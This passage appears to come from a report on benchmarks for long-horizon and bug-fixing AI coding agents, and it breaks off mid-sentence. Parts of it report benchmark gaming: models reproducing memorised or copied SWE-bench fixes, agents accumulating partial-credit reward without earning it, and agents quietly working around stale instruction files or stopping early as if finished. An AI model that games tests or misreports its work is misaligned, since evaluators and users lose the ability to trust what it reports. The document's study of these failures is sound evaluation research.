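The size of the effect depends partly on how Jin and colleagues chose the chains. They kept only chains in which a test model could fix more than half of the bugs when starting from a correct state, so that failures would reflect inherited work more than very hard bugs. In some chains, a later test also requires behaviour that no earlier bug report mentioned, so an agent could fail it after doing everything it was asked to do.

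### Building on a growing program

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses larger dependent stages. It divides the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of changes that serve one purpose. Some milestones depend on others, and the agent receives each one only after submitting those it depends on. In the continuous setting, all the agent's changes stay in the program, while in the independent setting it starts each milestone from a correct copy of the program.

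The main score combines two measures. Recall is the share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares the tests it has fixed with those it has broken:

precision = (fixed + 1) ÷ (fixed + broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent fixes eight of ten tests and breaks eight that used to pass. Its recall is 0.80, its precision is 0.53 and its score is 0.64, even though it has not completed the milestone and has introduced new faults.

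Scores exceeded 80 per cent in the independent setting, while the best score in the continuous setting was 38.03 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2 per cent in the independent setting to 21.1 per cent in the continuous one. These scores are separate from the share of milestones an agent fully completed. In the continuous setting, the highest such share was 13.37 per cent, by Gemini 3 Pro, and most of those milestones came early in the sequence.

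As with the per-bug rate in ChainSWE, the score is an average over stages, so more stages do not automatically lower it. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, but precision levelled off because damage to existing features built up faster than the agents repaired it. One early fault could make tests fail in many later milestones, so a large drop in the score does not necessarily mean many separate mistakes. Agents that repeatedly edited the same files without running the tests did worst.

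### Where long runs go wrong

Both benchmarks study programming, where every change stays in the files. Wang and colleagues looked for similar failures in four kinds of work: using websites, operating a computer, querying databases and controlling a simulated robot. They lengthened tasks either by inserting necessary steps, such as an extra permission check, or by joining separate tasks. They collected more than 700 tasks and 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

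In all four areas, success stayed steady or declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. If each step had the same independent chance *p* of success, the success rate over *n* steps would be *p*ⁿ, which falls fastest at the start and then flattens out. The difference suggests that something besides ordinary errors contributed to the drop. But Wang and colleagues did not test the added steps separately, so some of them may have been harder. The drop also came at different lengths, very early for websites and later for databases, so no single number of steps marks where it begins.

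They sorted the failures into seven categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | The agent does not notice that a command has failed and carries on |
| Instruction | It puts a block in the matching bowl when the request was for a mismatching one |
| Planning | It deletes the backup before the data transfer has finished |
| Accumulated errors | It leaves a filter out of an early table and bases all later figures on that table |
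| False assumption | It assumes that every database table has a column with a creation date |
| Forgetting | It filters a shop's results for new goods and later adds a refurbished item to the basket |
| Memory limit | Counts it read earlier drop out of the model's context |

The first four categories made up 72.5 per cent of failures, and Wang and colleagues attribute them to the way a run unfolds. They attribute the other three, which made up 27.5 per cent, to the agent's design. They regard accumulated errors, forgetting and memory limits as mainly problems of long tasks, whereas the remaining four of the seven categories also occur in short ones. A test of single calls could therefore catch a tendency to misread instructions, but the agent would have little opportunity to forget them.

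A language model assigned most of these labels, and the evidence for its accuracy is limited. Wang and colleagues compared its labels with one person's on 40 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.84, but two human experts who labelled 40 runs had a kappa of only 0.61. A run can also belong to several categories. The shares are a reasonable guide to what to look for in a transcript, but they do not establish what caused each failure.

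### All-or-nothing grading and partial credit

The graders for the invented suite's goal chains give a pass or a fail. If the assistant books the right hour but forgets the agenda, it gets the same result as one that never opens the inbox. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* instead divides each task into subtasks and gives each a score *r* between 0 and 1. The score for the whole task is a weighted average:

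*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ) ÷ (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

The weights *w* are equal unless the designers give the final goal more weight. Some subtasks, such as getting a service to respond, are scored as either done or not done. Others, such as reproducing a published figure to within some margin, can earn partial credit. Li and colleagues ran 17 models on the 46 tasks, most with a limit of about 90 minutes per task. They counted a task as passed if *R* was at least 0.95.

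In the October 2026 version of the results, Grok 4.5 came first. It passed 28.3 per cent of tasks at that threshold and 19.6 per cent when the threshold was a perfect score. Ten of the 17 models completed no task perfectly, so all-or-nothing grading would have put them level. Partial credit separated them:

| Score for the run | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |
| 0.05 to just under 0.95 | 491 | 62.8% |
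| 0.95 or more | 50 | 6.4% |

Kimi K2.6, for example, passed no tasks at the 0.95 threshold but scored between 0.75 and 0.95 on five. Such partial scores would help a developer choose what to improve, as would a record of how each run ended. In 79 per cent of the unsuccessful runs, the agent was still working when time ran out. In 14 other unsuccessful runs, it stopped early with a score of 0.75 or more, apparently treating the task as finished. More time might help in the first case but not in the second.

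Partial credit can hide whether the result is usable. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests and tested each product only when it was finished. The three strongest models passed up to 98 per cent of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65 per cent of builds.

The gap between those two figures does not show that long work adds difficulty of its own. The 17 products have 544 test plans, an average of 32 each. If each plan had a 98 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, about 52 per cent of products (0.98³²) would work fully, which is fewer than actually did. Newer models are also improving quickly. Across three releases of one model family, the share of products that worked fully on a single attempt rose from 3 to 53 per cent.

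An average can even reward an agent for making things worse. Suppose the office assistant reads the replies correctly, finds a free hour, books the wrong day and sends everyone an agenda with the wrong date. With equal weights and a lenient check on the agenda, it scores 75 per cent, although the user would have been better off had it done nothing. An agent trained on partial credit may learn to collect the easy points. *T1* (2026), which describes training a command-line agent on such scores, warns that an agent can accumulate this kind of reward without earning it. The agent's developers therefore removed tasks with weak checks.

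A score taken at the end also leaves out the order of events. An agent that completes 80 per cent of a task and then undoes half of that work scores 40 per cent, the same as one that never got past 40 per cent. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) points out that repeated checks during a run can show whether progress continued, stalled or was lost. For the meeting chain, the company could report the share of chains completed and the stage each failed chain reached. It could count a chain as failed if it produced any wrong booking or email, even if every other step went right.

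### What a passed chain shows

When testers start each stage separately, they give the agent a correct starting state and tell it what to do next. In a chain, the agent has to produce the starting state and decide what to do next for itself. For example, a request to find an hour when Ana, Ben and Chloe are free supplies both the names and the task. In the full chain, the assistant has to get the names from the inbox and work out what they are for. Unlike passing the four stages separately, completing the chain shows that the assistant turned a goal into stages, carried the names and the time from one stage to the next, and left the calendar in a state that its later steps could use.

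Passing a long chain of steps adds more evidence when the later steps depend on the earlier ones. Completing a hundred independent renames shows that an agent can keep count and stay accurate as its history grows. Completing the four-stage database move also shows that the agent's early work was good enough to build on. Neither result shows that every step went right the first time, because a grader that checks only the final state also passes an agent that made a mistake and corrected it.

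The assistant completed three chains, so it can sometimes reach a goal through several dependent stages with these tools. To find out whether chaining itself causes some of its failures, the company would have to estimate the horizon residual for each chain, which would take far more than five runs.

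## What does fixing a real bug show?

At the top level of the invented suite, the office assistant has to fix a bug in calendar software, starting from a complaint that describes only a symptom. Most repair tests use bugs in other people's software, because open-source projects publish their code, bug reports and fixes. The calendar bug is in one of the assistant's own tools, but testers can build and grade the task the same way.

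### How testers turn a project's history into a task

Developers of an open-source project keep a record of every change to its code, often on the website GitHub. Someone who runs into a bug writes an issue, a report of what went wrong. A developer then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, often with new tests. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews the change and merges it into the main version if it is good enough.

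Testers can turn this record into a task:

1. They find a merged pull request that fixed a reported bug and added tests for it.
2. They restore the code to its state before the fix.
3. They give the agent the faulty code and the issue, but hold back the developer's fix and the new tests.
4. When the agent has finished, they add the new tests and run them along with the existing ones.

At least one of the new tests must fail before the developer's fix and pass after it, while the existing tests pass both times.

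In the invented suite, suppose a user complains that her weekly 10:00 meeting appears at 11:00 on Monday 30 March, the day after the clocks went forward. The calendar tool calculates each repeat by adding 168 hours (seven 24-hour days) to the previous meeting. The week of the clock change has only 167 hours, so the next meeting is an hour late. The developers' own fix adds seven calendar days and keeps the same clock time. Their fail-to-pass test creates a 10:00 meeting on 23 March and checks that the next one is at 10:00 on 30 March. An existing test checks a weekly meeting in June.

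The table shows how four possible patches (sets of changes to the code) would do.

| What the patch does | Fail-to-pass test | Existing tests | Is the bug fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds calendar days for every kind of repeat | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Subtracts an hour from any repeat that crosses the March clock change | Pass | Pass | No, meetings still shift in October |
| Adds calendar days for weekly meetings only | Pass | Pass | Partly, monthly meetings still shift |
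| Subtracts an hour from every repeat | Pass | Fail | No, meetings in June are now wrong |

Three of the four patches pass all the tests, but only one of them fixes the whole bug. The developers could catch the October error with a second test, but they would first have to think of adding it, and the user complained only about March.

### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

Researchers were testing repair programs on real bugs long before language models could do this work. Defects4J, a widely used collection, has more than 800 bugs from Java libraries. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) explains that Defects4J also supplies tests that expose each bug, so a repair program can check its attempts against them. SWE-bench, which came out in 2023, withholds such tests, which puts the program closer to the position of a developer who receives a new bug report.

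SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. According to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), 850 come from the web framework Django and 386 from the mathematics library SymPy, which together make up more than half of the benchmark.

Many of the original tasks had vague descriptions, or tests that a correct fix could fail. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* justifies the effort partly on safety grounds, since a faulty evaluation could lead the company to underestimate or overestimate what a model can do in important risk categories. Verified soon became a standard score for developers to report when they released a model.

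OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) that it had stopped reporting these scores. The best result had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

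| Flaw | Share of audited tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular way of fixing the bug | 35.5% | The tests for the code checker Pylint use a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions |
| Wide tests, which check for work outside the description | 18.8% | A change to SymPy fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees only one of them |
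| Other | 5.1% | |

These shares do not apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed. They still amount to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, even if the other 362 have no faults. If no agent could pass the 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, only three points above the best result at the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of tasks contain errors. Its page *SWE-bench Verified* cites that estimate and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

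Some models' training data included the projects and their fixes, which are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests needed a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its reasoning, along with roughly which version of Django had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the benchmark, and all three reproduced details of original fixes. Memorizing a fix helps more when the tests are narrow, because the fix contains the exact names that the tests require.

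OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' change histories. Epoch AI prevents such copying in its own runs of Verified by deleting all history after the issue's date and blocking network access.

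DeepSWE, which *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes as a likely successor, uses new problems and tests that people write for real projects, so there is no published solution for a model to memorize. But its tasks mainly involve adding features. A suite of real bugs with known fixes always carries some risk that an agent has seen the answers, unless the developers keep the fixes private.

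### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

In a real project, a patch has to satisfy a maintainer as well as the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

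They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR used this figure as a baseline. If maintainers accepted a model's patches on 34 per cent of tasks, its adjusted score would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50 per cent.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the model-written patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others had errors that the tests missed, such as breaking unrelated code or not solving the reported problem. METR also tried a lower standard, counting a patch as a success if a maintainer judged it more than 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still only about half of their test scores, so disagreements over finishing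 touches cannot explain most of the gap.

The comparison was harsh on the agents because they had a single attempt, while human developers usually get comments and revise their work. METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made the comparison more lenient. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current agents may do better.

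METR found few cases where the tests rejected a patch that maintainers would have accepted. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and they would have accepted a failed patch on only one. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because a patch can fail due to an unfair test and still be too poor to merge. OpenAI looked at tasks that a model often failed and checked whether a correct patch could fail the tests, whereas METR checked whether maintainers would merge the patches that had failed.

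### FrontierCode

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to make the grader reflect maintainers' judgement. They work with Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

| Question | How the grader checks |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | It runs hidden tests, and on complex tasks a language model can adapt them to the names the agent chose |
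| Does everything else still work? | It runs the project's own build and checks |
| Are the agent's own tests any good? | It runs them on the original code, where they should fail |
| Does the patch change only what it needs to? | It limits which files and how many lines may change |
| Is the code readable and in the project's style? | A language model reviews it against written instructions |

Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

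Adapting the tests would help with cases like the Pylint task, where a correct patch fails because it lacks a function with a certain name, but it also makes the result depend partly on a language model's judgement. To find weaknesses, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference to see whether it fails.

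The standard requires more than working code. In one task, the agent has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the others directly to the error output. A user would see the same text either way, but the patch fails a blocker because, if someone later changed where the function prints, the first line of a multi-line warning would go to one place and the rest to another.

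Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps this method but has larger tasks and 43 per cent more blockers. Some criteria test thoroughness. If the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. In the calendar example, the patch that corrects weekly meetings but not monthly ones would fail such a criterion.

At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 per cent and Grok 4.7 with 28.6 per cent. These figures are averages of weighted scores, not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. The tasks include performance improvements and other work as well as bug fixes. In 80 per cent of them, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle faults in the merged versions.

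Cognition decided not to publish the first version's tasks, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from auditing them. Epoch AI's page *FrontierCode 1.1*, which covers an earlier release, has the label "Not enough info".

### SWE-sweep: bugs that nobody has pointed out

A SWE-bench agent starts with a report from someone who has already noticed that the software isn't working properly. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a whole project without such a report and asks it to find and fix every bug. The agent isn't told what the bugs are, where they are or how many there are.

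To build the benchmark, the researchers started from about 704,000 pull requests in 100 projects and kept those that fixed a reported bug and included tests. They estimated how long each bug had been in the code from the date the faulty lines were last edited. They then picked the version of each project that contained the most bugs, confirmed that the hidden tests failed without the developers' fix and passed with it, and removed unsuitable cases. This left 4,068 bugs in 22 programming languages, with 4 to 239 per project.

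A bug had to be discoverable, meaning an agent could tell from the project's documentation, tests or code that the behaviour was wrong. Without this condition, agents would be penalised for not guessing what the maintainers wanted. Three language models judged each candidate three times, and Lieret and colleagues kept only those that the models accepted every time. Four people checked a random sample of 50, and for 98 per cent of these, three of the four agreed that the bug was discoverable.

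Each agent had up to 12 hours and 1,000 steps per project. A bug counted as fixed if all its hidden tests passed and the project's original tests still passed.

| Model (at its highest tested effort) | Bugs fixed | Average cost per project |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7% | $72.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5% | $2.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.5% | $3.57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.3% | $53.63 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.6% | $24.51 |
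| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.5% | $1.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.1% | $0.06 |

The best agent fixed about 190 of the 4,068 bugs. It fixed 13.4 per cent of those in projects under 100,000 lines of code and 1.2 per cent of those in projects over 500,000. The newer models at the top of the FrontierCode 2.0 results were not among the seven tested.

To find out what made the task so hard, Lieret and colleagues gave the agents different amounts of help on 20 of the projects, which had 684 bugs in total. "Line ranges" are the places that the developers' fixes changed. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the agent worked on all of a project's bugs in one run.

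| Information for the agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| File names | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| File names and line ranges | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| File names and line ranges, separate run for each bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Issue reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Issue reports and line ranges | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Issue reports and line ranges, separate run for each bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

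Sol fixed about 515 of the 684 bugs when given the issue reports, compared with about 33 without any help. Lieret and colleagues conclude that identifying and locating a bug is much harder than repairing it.

The results also suggest that the hardest part of that work for Sol was recognising that something was wrong, even when it was looking at the right lines. Its rate rose to only 19.2 per cent when it was given the locations of the faulty lines, but to 75.3 per cent when it was given a description of the symptoms. Adding the locations to the descriptions raised the rate by less than three points. A bug report supplies the knowledge that something is wrong, because the person who wrote it has compared what the software did with what it should have done.

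Luna also struggled to handle many bugs at once. When it had both the reports and the line ranges, a separate run for each bug raised its rate from 43.8 to 82.9 per cent, close to Sol's. Much of the difference between the two models on reported bugs therefore came from the length of the work. In the runs that Lieret and colleagues analysed, agents also undid some of their own successes: 28 repairs passed their tests at some point but no longer did at the end.

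The 4.7 per cent probably understates how many real bugs the agents fixed. An agent gets credit only for fixing bugs that developers later reported and fixed, not ones that nobody has noticed yet. Under the definition of a fixed bug, breaking one original test would also void every repair the agent had made in that project. Lieret and colleagues give no human score for the same task, but a maintainer would not necessarily spot these bugs quickly, since the faulty lines had already gone unchanged for a median of 481 days and the developers' fixes arrived a median of 293 days later.

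The choice of harness does not explain the low scores. On some of the projects, Sol fixed 2.9 per cent of bugs in the simple harness that Lieret and colleagues used throughout, and 1.6 per cent in OpenAI's own Codex. Repeated attempts helped somewhat. On the five projects with the most bugs, ten independent runs of Luna together fixed 4.1 per cent, compared with about 1.6 per cent for a single run.

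### What a suite should disclose about a bug

"The agent fixed a real bug" can describe an agent that received a clear report, one that received the faulty lines, or one that noticed the problem by itself. Sol's results on the same 684 bugs ranged from 4.8 to 87.3 per cent, depending on the information it received and whether it could work on the bugs one at a time. To interpret a score, readers therefore need at least four facts about each repair task.

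| Fact | Why it matters | In the invented suite |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the bug | An agent with a report does not have to recognise that anything is wrong | A user |
| What information the agent received | A symptom, a file name and a line number each leave different work to do | The user's complaint and the code |
| Whether the fix was already public | The agent may remember the fix or look it up | No, the developers kept it private |
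| Who wrote the tests, and when | People who have already written a fix may test for its details | The developers, after writing their own fix |

Public rankings often leave out such details. Martinez and Franch found that the SWE-bench leaderboards do not require entrants to explain how they obtained their results. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. The trail would include the results of any audit, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

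These facts support the claim that the office assistant, given a user's complaint, changed the calendar code so that one wrong appointment came out right and the existing tests still passed. This is narrower than the claim that it "can repair software". The company could strengthen the evidence by adding tests for October and for monthly meetings, and by having a developer who did not write the original fix review the patch. To find out whether the assistant could have discovered the bug without the user, the company would have to give it the code with no complaint and see whether it found the bug.

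## When does a repair count as self-repair?

The office assistant fixed a bug in its own calendar tool, so the company might announce that its agent can repair itself. But people use "self-repair" for at least four abilities, and evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the others.

| Kind of self-repair | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Revising an answer after an error message | The assistant writes a script to find a free hour, the script crashes, and it tries again | It succeeds more often than it would with fresh attempts at the same cost |
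| Fixing a program it wrote earlier | A script it wrote last month has started to miscount replies | A record that the agent wrote the faulty part, and its results on the same fault in someone else's program |
| Fixing its own harness | Its calendar tool shifts appointments by an hour | The same model, restarted with the patch, completes tasks that used to fail |
| Noticing unprompted that something is broken | Nobody has complained, but it sees that the calendar and an invitation disagree | It reports the fault when there is one and stays quiet when there is none |

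### Revising an answer after an error message

A model writes a program, the harness tests it, and if the program fails, the model gets it back with the error message. Developers often measure the benefit of this feedback by comparing the success rate after several rounds with the rate on the first attempt. But a model's output varies from run to run, so extra attempts raise the success rate even if the model makes no use of the feedback.

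Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem each time it starts afresh. In five independent attempts, it has an 83 per cent chance of solving it at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). If a repair loop reached 70 per cent after five attempts, it would seem to have gained 40 points over a single attempt, but the model would have done better by starting afresh each time without seeing its errors. A fair test therefore compares repair with fresh attempts using the same budget of attempts, tokens or money.

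*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compares repair with fresh attempts for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model Code Llama. Repair often helped only a little and sometimes not at all. On APPS, a set of programming problems from interviews and competitions, GPT-4 did best when it started from many different programs. Ten first drafts with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh attempts, while two first drafts with ten repairs each had only 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh attempts.

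Poor diagnosis seemed to limit GPT-4's self-repair. When Olausson and colleagues replaced its explanations of its errors with those of human programmers, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3 to 52.6 per cent. The models tested are long out of date, but later studies still need human explanations as a control.

#### A placebo for error messages

A model that retries after an error sees two new things: its failed program and the details of the failure. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated their effects with a placebo. The experiment used 378 short Python problems and three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After a failed first attempt, the model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions:

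- **Fresh attempt:** it gets the original problem again and nothing else.
- **Placebo:** it also gets its failed program and a notice that the program is wrong.
- **Feedback:** it gets the failed program with a failing input, the expected output and the actual output.
- **Reflection:** it gets the same feedback and an instruction to diagnose the fault before rewriting the program.

The table gives the share of problems solved.

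| Model size | First attempt only | Fresh attempts | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Fresh attempts worked best for the two smaller models. For the largest, they were statistically tied with reflection, which used 2.5 times as many tokens. Feedback was never measurably better than the placebo. It appears to improve the smallest model's result by 12.2 points over the first attempt alone, but that result is 6.1 points lower than with fresh attempts.

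Verma's explanation is anchoring, meaning that a model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits to it when it needs a new approach. Between 33 and 68 per cent of retries with the failed program in view were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14 per cent of fresh attempts. Longer prompts were probably not the cause, because adding solved examples of other problems to the prompt had no measurable effect.

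#### Do the results hold for stronger models?

The harm from anchoring shrank as first attempts got better. Across six configurations from two model families, the placebo's disadvantage ranged from 13.8 points for a model that solved 20 per cent of problems on the first attempt to 1.9 points for one that solved 71 per cent. This suggests that strong models would lose little or nothing by looking at their errors, but six configurations are too few to extrapolate from with confidence.

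Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, compared repair with fresh attempts on 164 short Python problems, allowing five attempts either way.

| Model | Repair | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Repair did worse than fresh attempts only on the smallest model, which fits Verma's trend, and it used fewer tokens on all four models. But the largest lead was about six problems. The two methods also differed in how the models chose tokens, as well as in the error message. The models always chose the most likely next token when repairing but sampled at random for the fresh attempts.

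Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most from repair on these 164 problems, rising from 73.2 to 90.2 per cent, but Arimbur did not test it with fresh attempts for comparison. Some of its first attempts may have failed only because the harness could not extract the program from a reply full of reasoning, so part of the gain may come from tidier formatting.

How much an error message helps probably depends on what it contains. In the same study, models eventually repaired about 77 per cent of programs that failed because of an undefined name, which the message identifies, but only about 45 per cent of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. Error messages in large projects often name a missing file or function that a model could not guess by starting again. In SWE-CHAIN, the benchmark of successive package upgrades, Claude Opus 4.7 improved its code when given a chance to fix errors, but redoing the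 upgrade from scratch might also have helped. Verma's and Arimbur's studies included none of the strongest models of late 2026, so the advantage of repair over fresh attempts has not been measured for those models.

### Fixing a program the agent wrote earlier

If the office assistant returns to a script it wrote last month and the harness hasn't kept the old conversation, the model reads the script as it would read anyone else's. The project's change history can show who wrote the faulty lines, but not whether authorship makes any difference. To test that, testers can give the agent the same fault in its own program and in someone else's.

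Work on mathematical reasoning suggests that whether a model corrects an error can depend on whether the error is in its own current output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models respond to errors in their own answers and to errors from outside. Many models failed to correct errors in their own answers that they could correct when the errors came from outside. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5 per cent, and was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Models made some of the missing corrections when they were made to continue with a word such as "But" or "However", so they had knowledge they were not using.

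Repairing an old program in a file is a different case because the model is no longer writing it. ChainSWE comes closer, but its agents struggled with their own earlier edits mainly because those edits were incomplete, which would also hinder another agent. If an agent repairs its own programs and other people's equally well, its results are evidence of ordinary repair skill, and "self" indicates only who wrote the code.

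### Fixing the harness

Faults in a harness can be quite different from faults in other software. *Can Agents Fix Agent Issues?* (Rahardja, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorted 201 bug reports and feature requests from 16 agent projects. Nearly a third concerned how the harness operates the model, such as code that misreads the model's output or exceeds its context limit. Others involved tools, memory, or loops that never end. Only about a fifth were problems that any program might have.

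They turned 50 of the reports into a benchmark, AgentIssue-Bench, which took about 500 hours of work. Models give varying outputs and outside services change, so many of the reported failures would not reappear. Rahardja and colleagues kept a task only if its test failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix in three repetitions. The agents they tested correctly resolved between 0.67 and 4.67 per cent of the tasks. (An early version of the paper gave 3.33 to 12.67 per cent, and those figures still circulate.)

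*AGENTBUG-SMITH* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this work. Its software searches public agent projects for bug reports, uses a language model to pick those whose fix changed part of the harness, builds a working copy of the project and writes a fail-to-pass test. The resulting benchmark, Live-Harness-Bench, has 200 bugs. About three in ten involve tools, and another three in ten involve memory and managing the model's context.

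| Repair agent | Passed the tests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 19.5% | 9.0% |
| OpenHands | 17.5% | 8.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 6.0% | 3.5% |

A patch counts as "correct" if people judged it equivalent to the developers' own. By that standard, 21 of the 39 mini-SWE-agent patches that passed the tests were wrong. The agent edited the right file about three-quarters of the time, so finding the file was not its main difficulty.

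All three agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of what the strongest current agents can do. Cheng and colleagues also derived written repair instructions from 121 of the bugs. With these instructions, mini-SWE-agent correctly fixed six of the other 79 bugs, up from one.

#### Whose harness is it?

In both benchmarks, the repairing agent runs on a working harness and edits a copy of another agent's harness. The same is true of *SelfHeal*, despite its name. Islam, Raza and Wardat (2026) tested this system, in which one agent writes fixes and a second criticises them, on 37 bugs in other agents' programs. All three studies measure whether an agent can repair harness code, an ability it would need to repair itself.

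An agent with a faulty harness also has to use that harness to make the repair. Wang and Sang's harness did not recognise the model's tool calls. The model could not have fixed this by itself, because a call to an editing tool would have failed in the same way. Other faults leave the agent able to work, as when the office assistant's calendar tool is wrong but it can still edit files.

To show that an agent has repaired its own harness, testers would let it work on the harness it is running on, install its patch and restart it with the same model. They would then rerun the tasks that used to fail, along with some that used to succeed. They would also have to decide whether the harness was at fault, which developers and users often dispute. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) describes a case in which a harness prompted a model to answer YES or NO and the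 model worded its answer differently. The harness's developers changed their code to accept answers such as "Not relevant (NO)", although one could equally blame the model for ignoring the instruction.

#### Working around a fault

An agent can also finish its task without repairing the fault that got in its way. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied instruction files, which tell a coding agent how to work on a project and which the harness loads at the start of every session. They took three real files with an outdated line, such as a command to run tests in a folder that no longer exists. In 732 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed bugs in the same projects with the line left outdated, corrected or removed.

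The agents acted on the outdated line in 133 runs and worked around the problem in 130. In 21 runs, they mentioned the problem in their final report. They never corrected the file or recommended correcting it, so the next agent would face the same problem. The request was only to fix a bug in the code, so this does not show that they couldn't correct the file. A grader that checks only the bug fix would give nearly every run full marks.

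The fault was also easy to miss. The agents usually shortened the test command's output by passing it through a second program, and the harness then reported success even though no tests had run. Sonnet's first check of its own fix ran no tests in 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated test command.

### Noticing that something is broken

In most repair tests, somebody has already noticed the bug. SWE-sweep removes the bug report but still tells the agent to look for bugs. For an agent that works unattended, a more relevant question is whether anything alerts it when its work starts to fail.

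Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied agents that write a program to do a task and then leave it to run without them. Their main experiments used OpenAI's coding agent Codex and had four stages:

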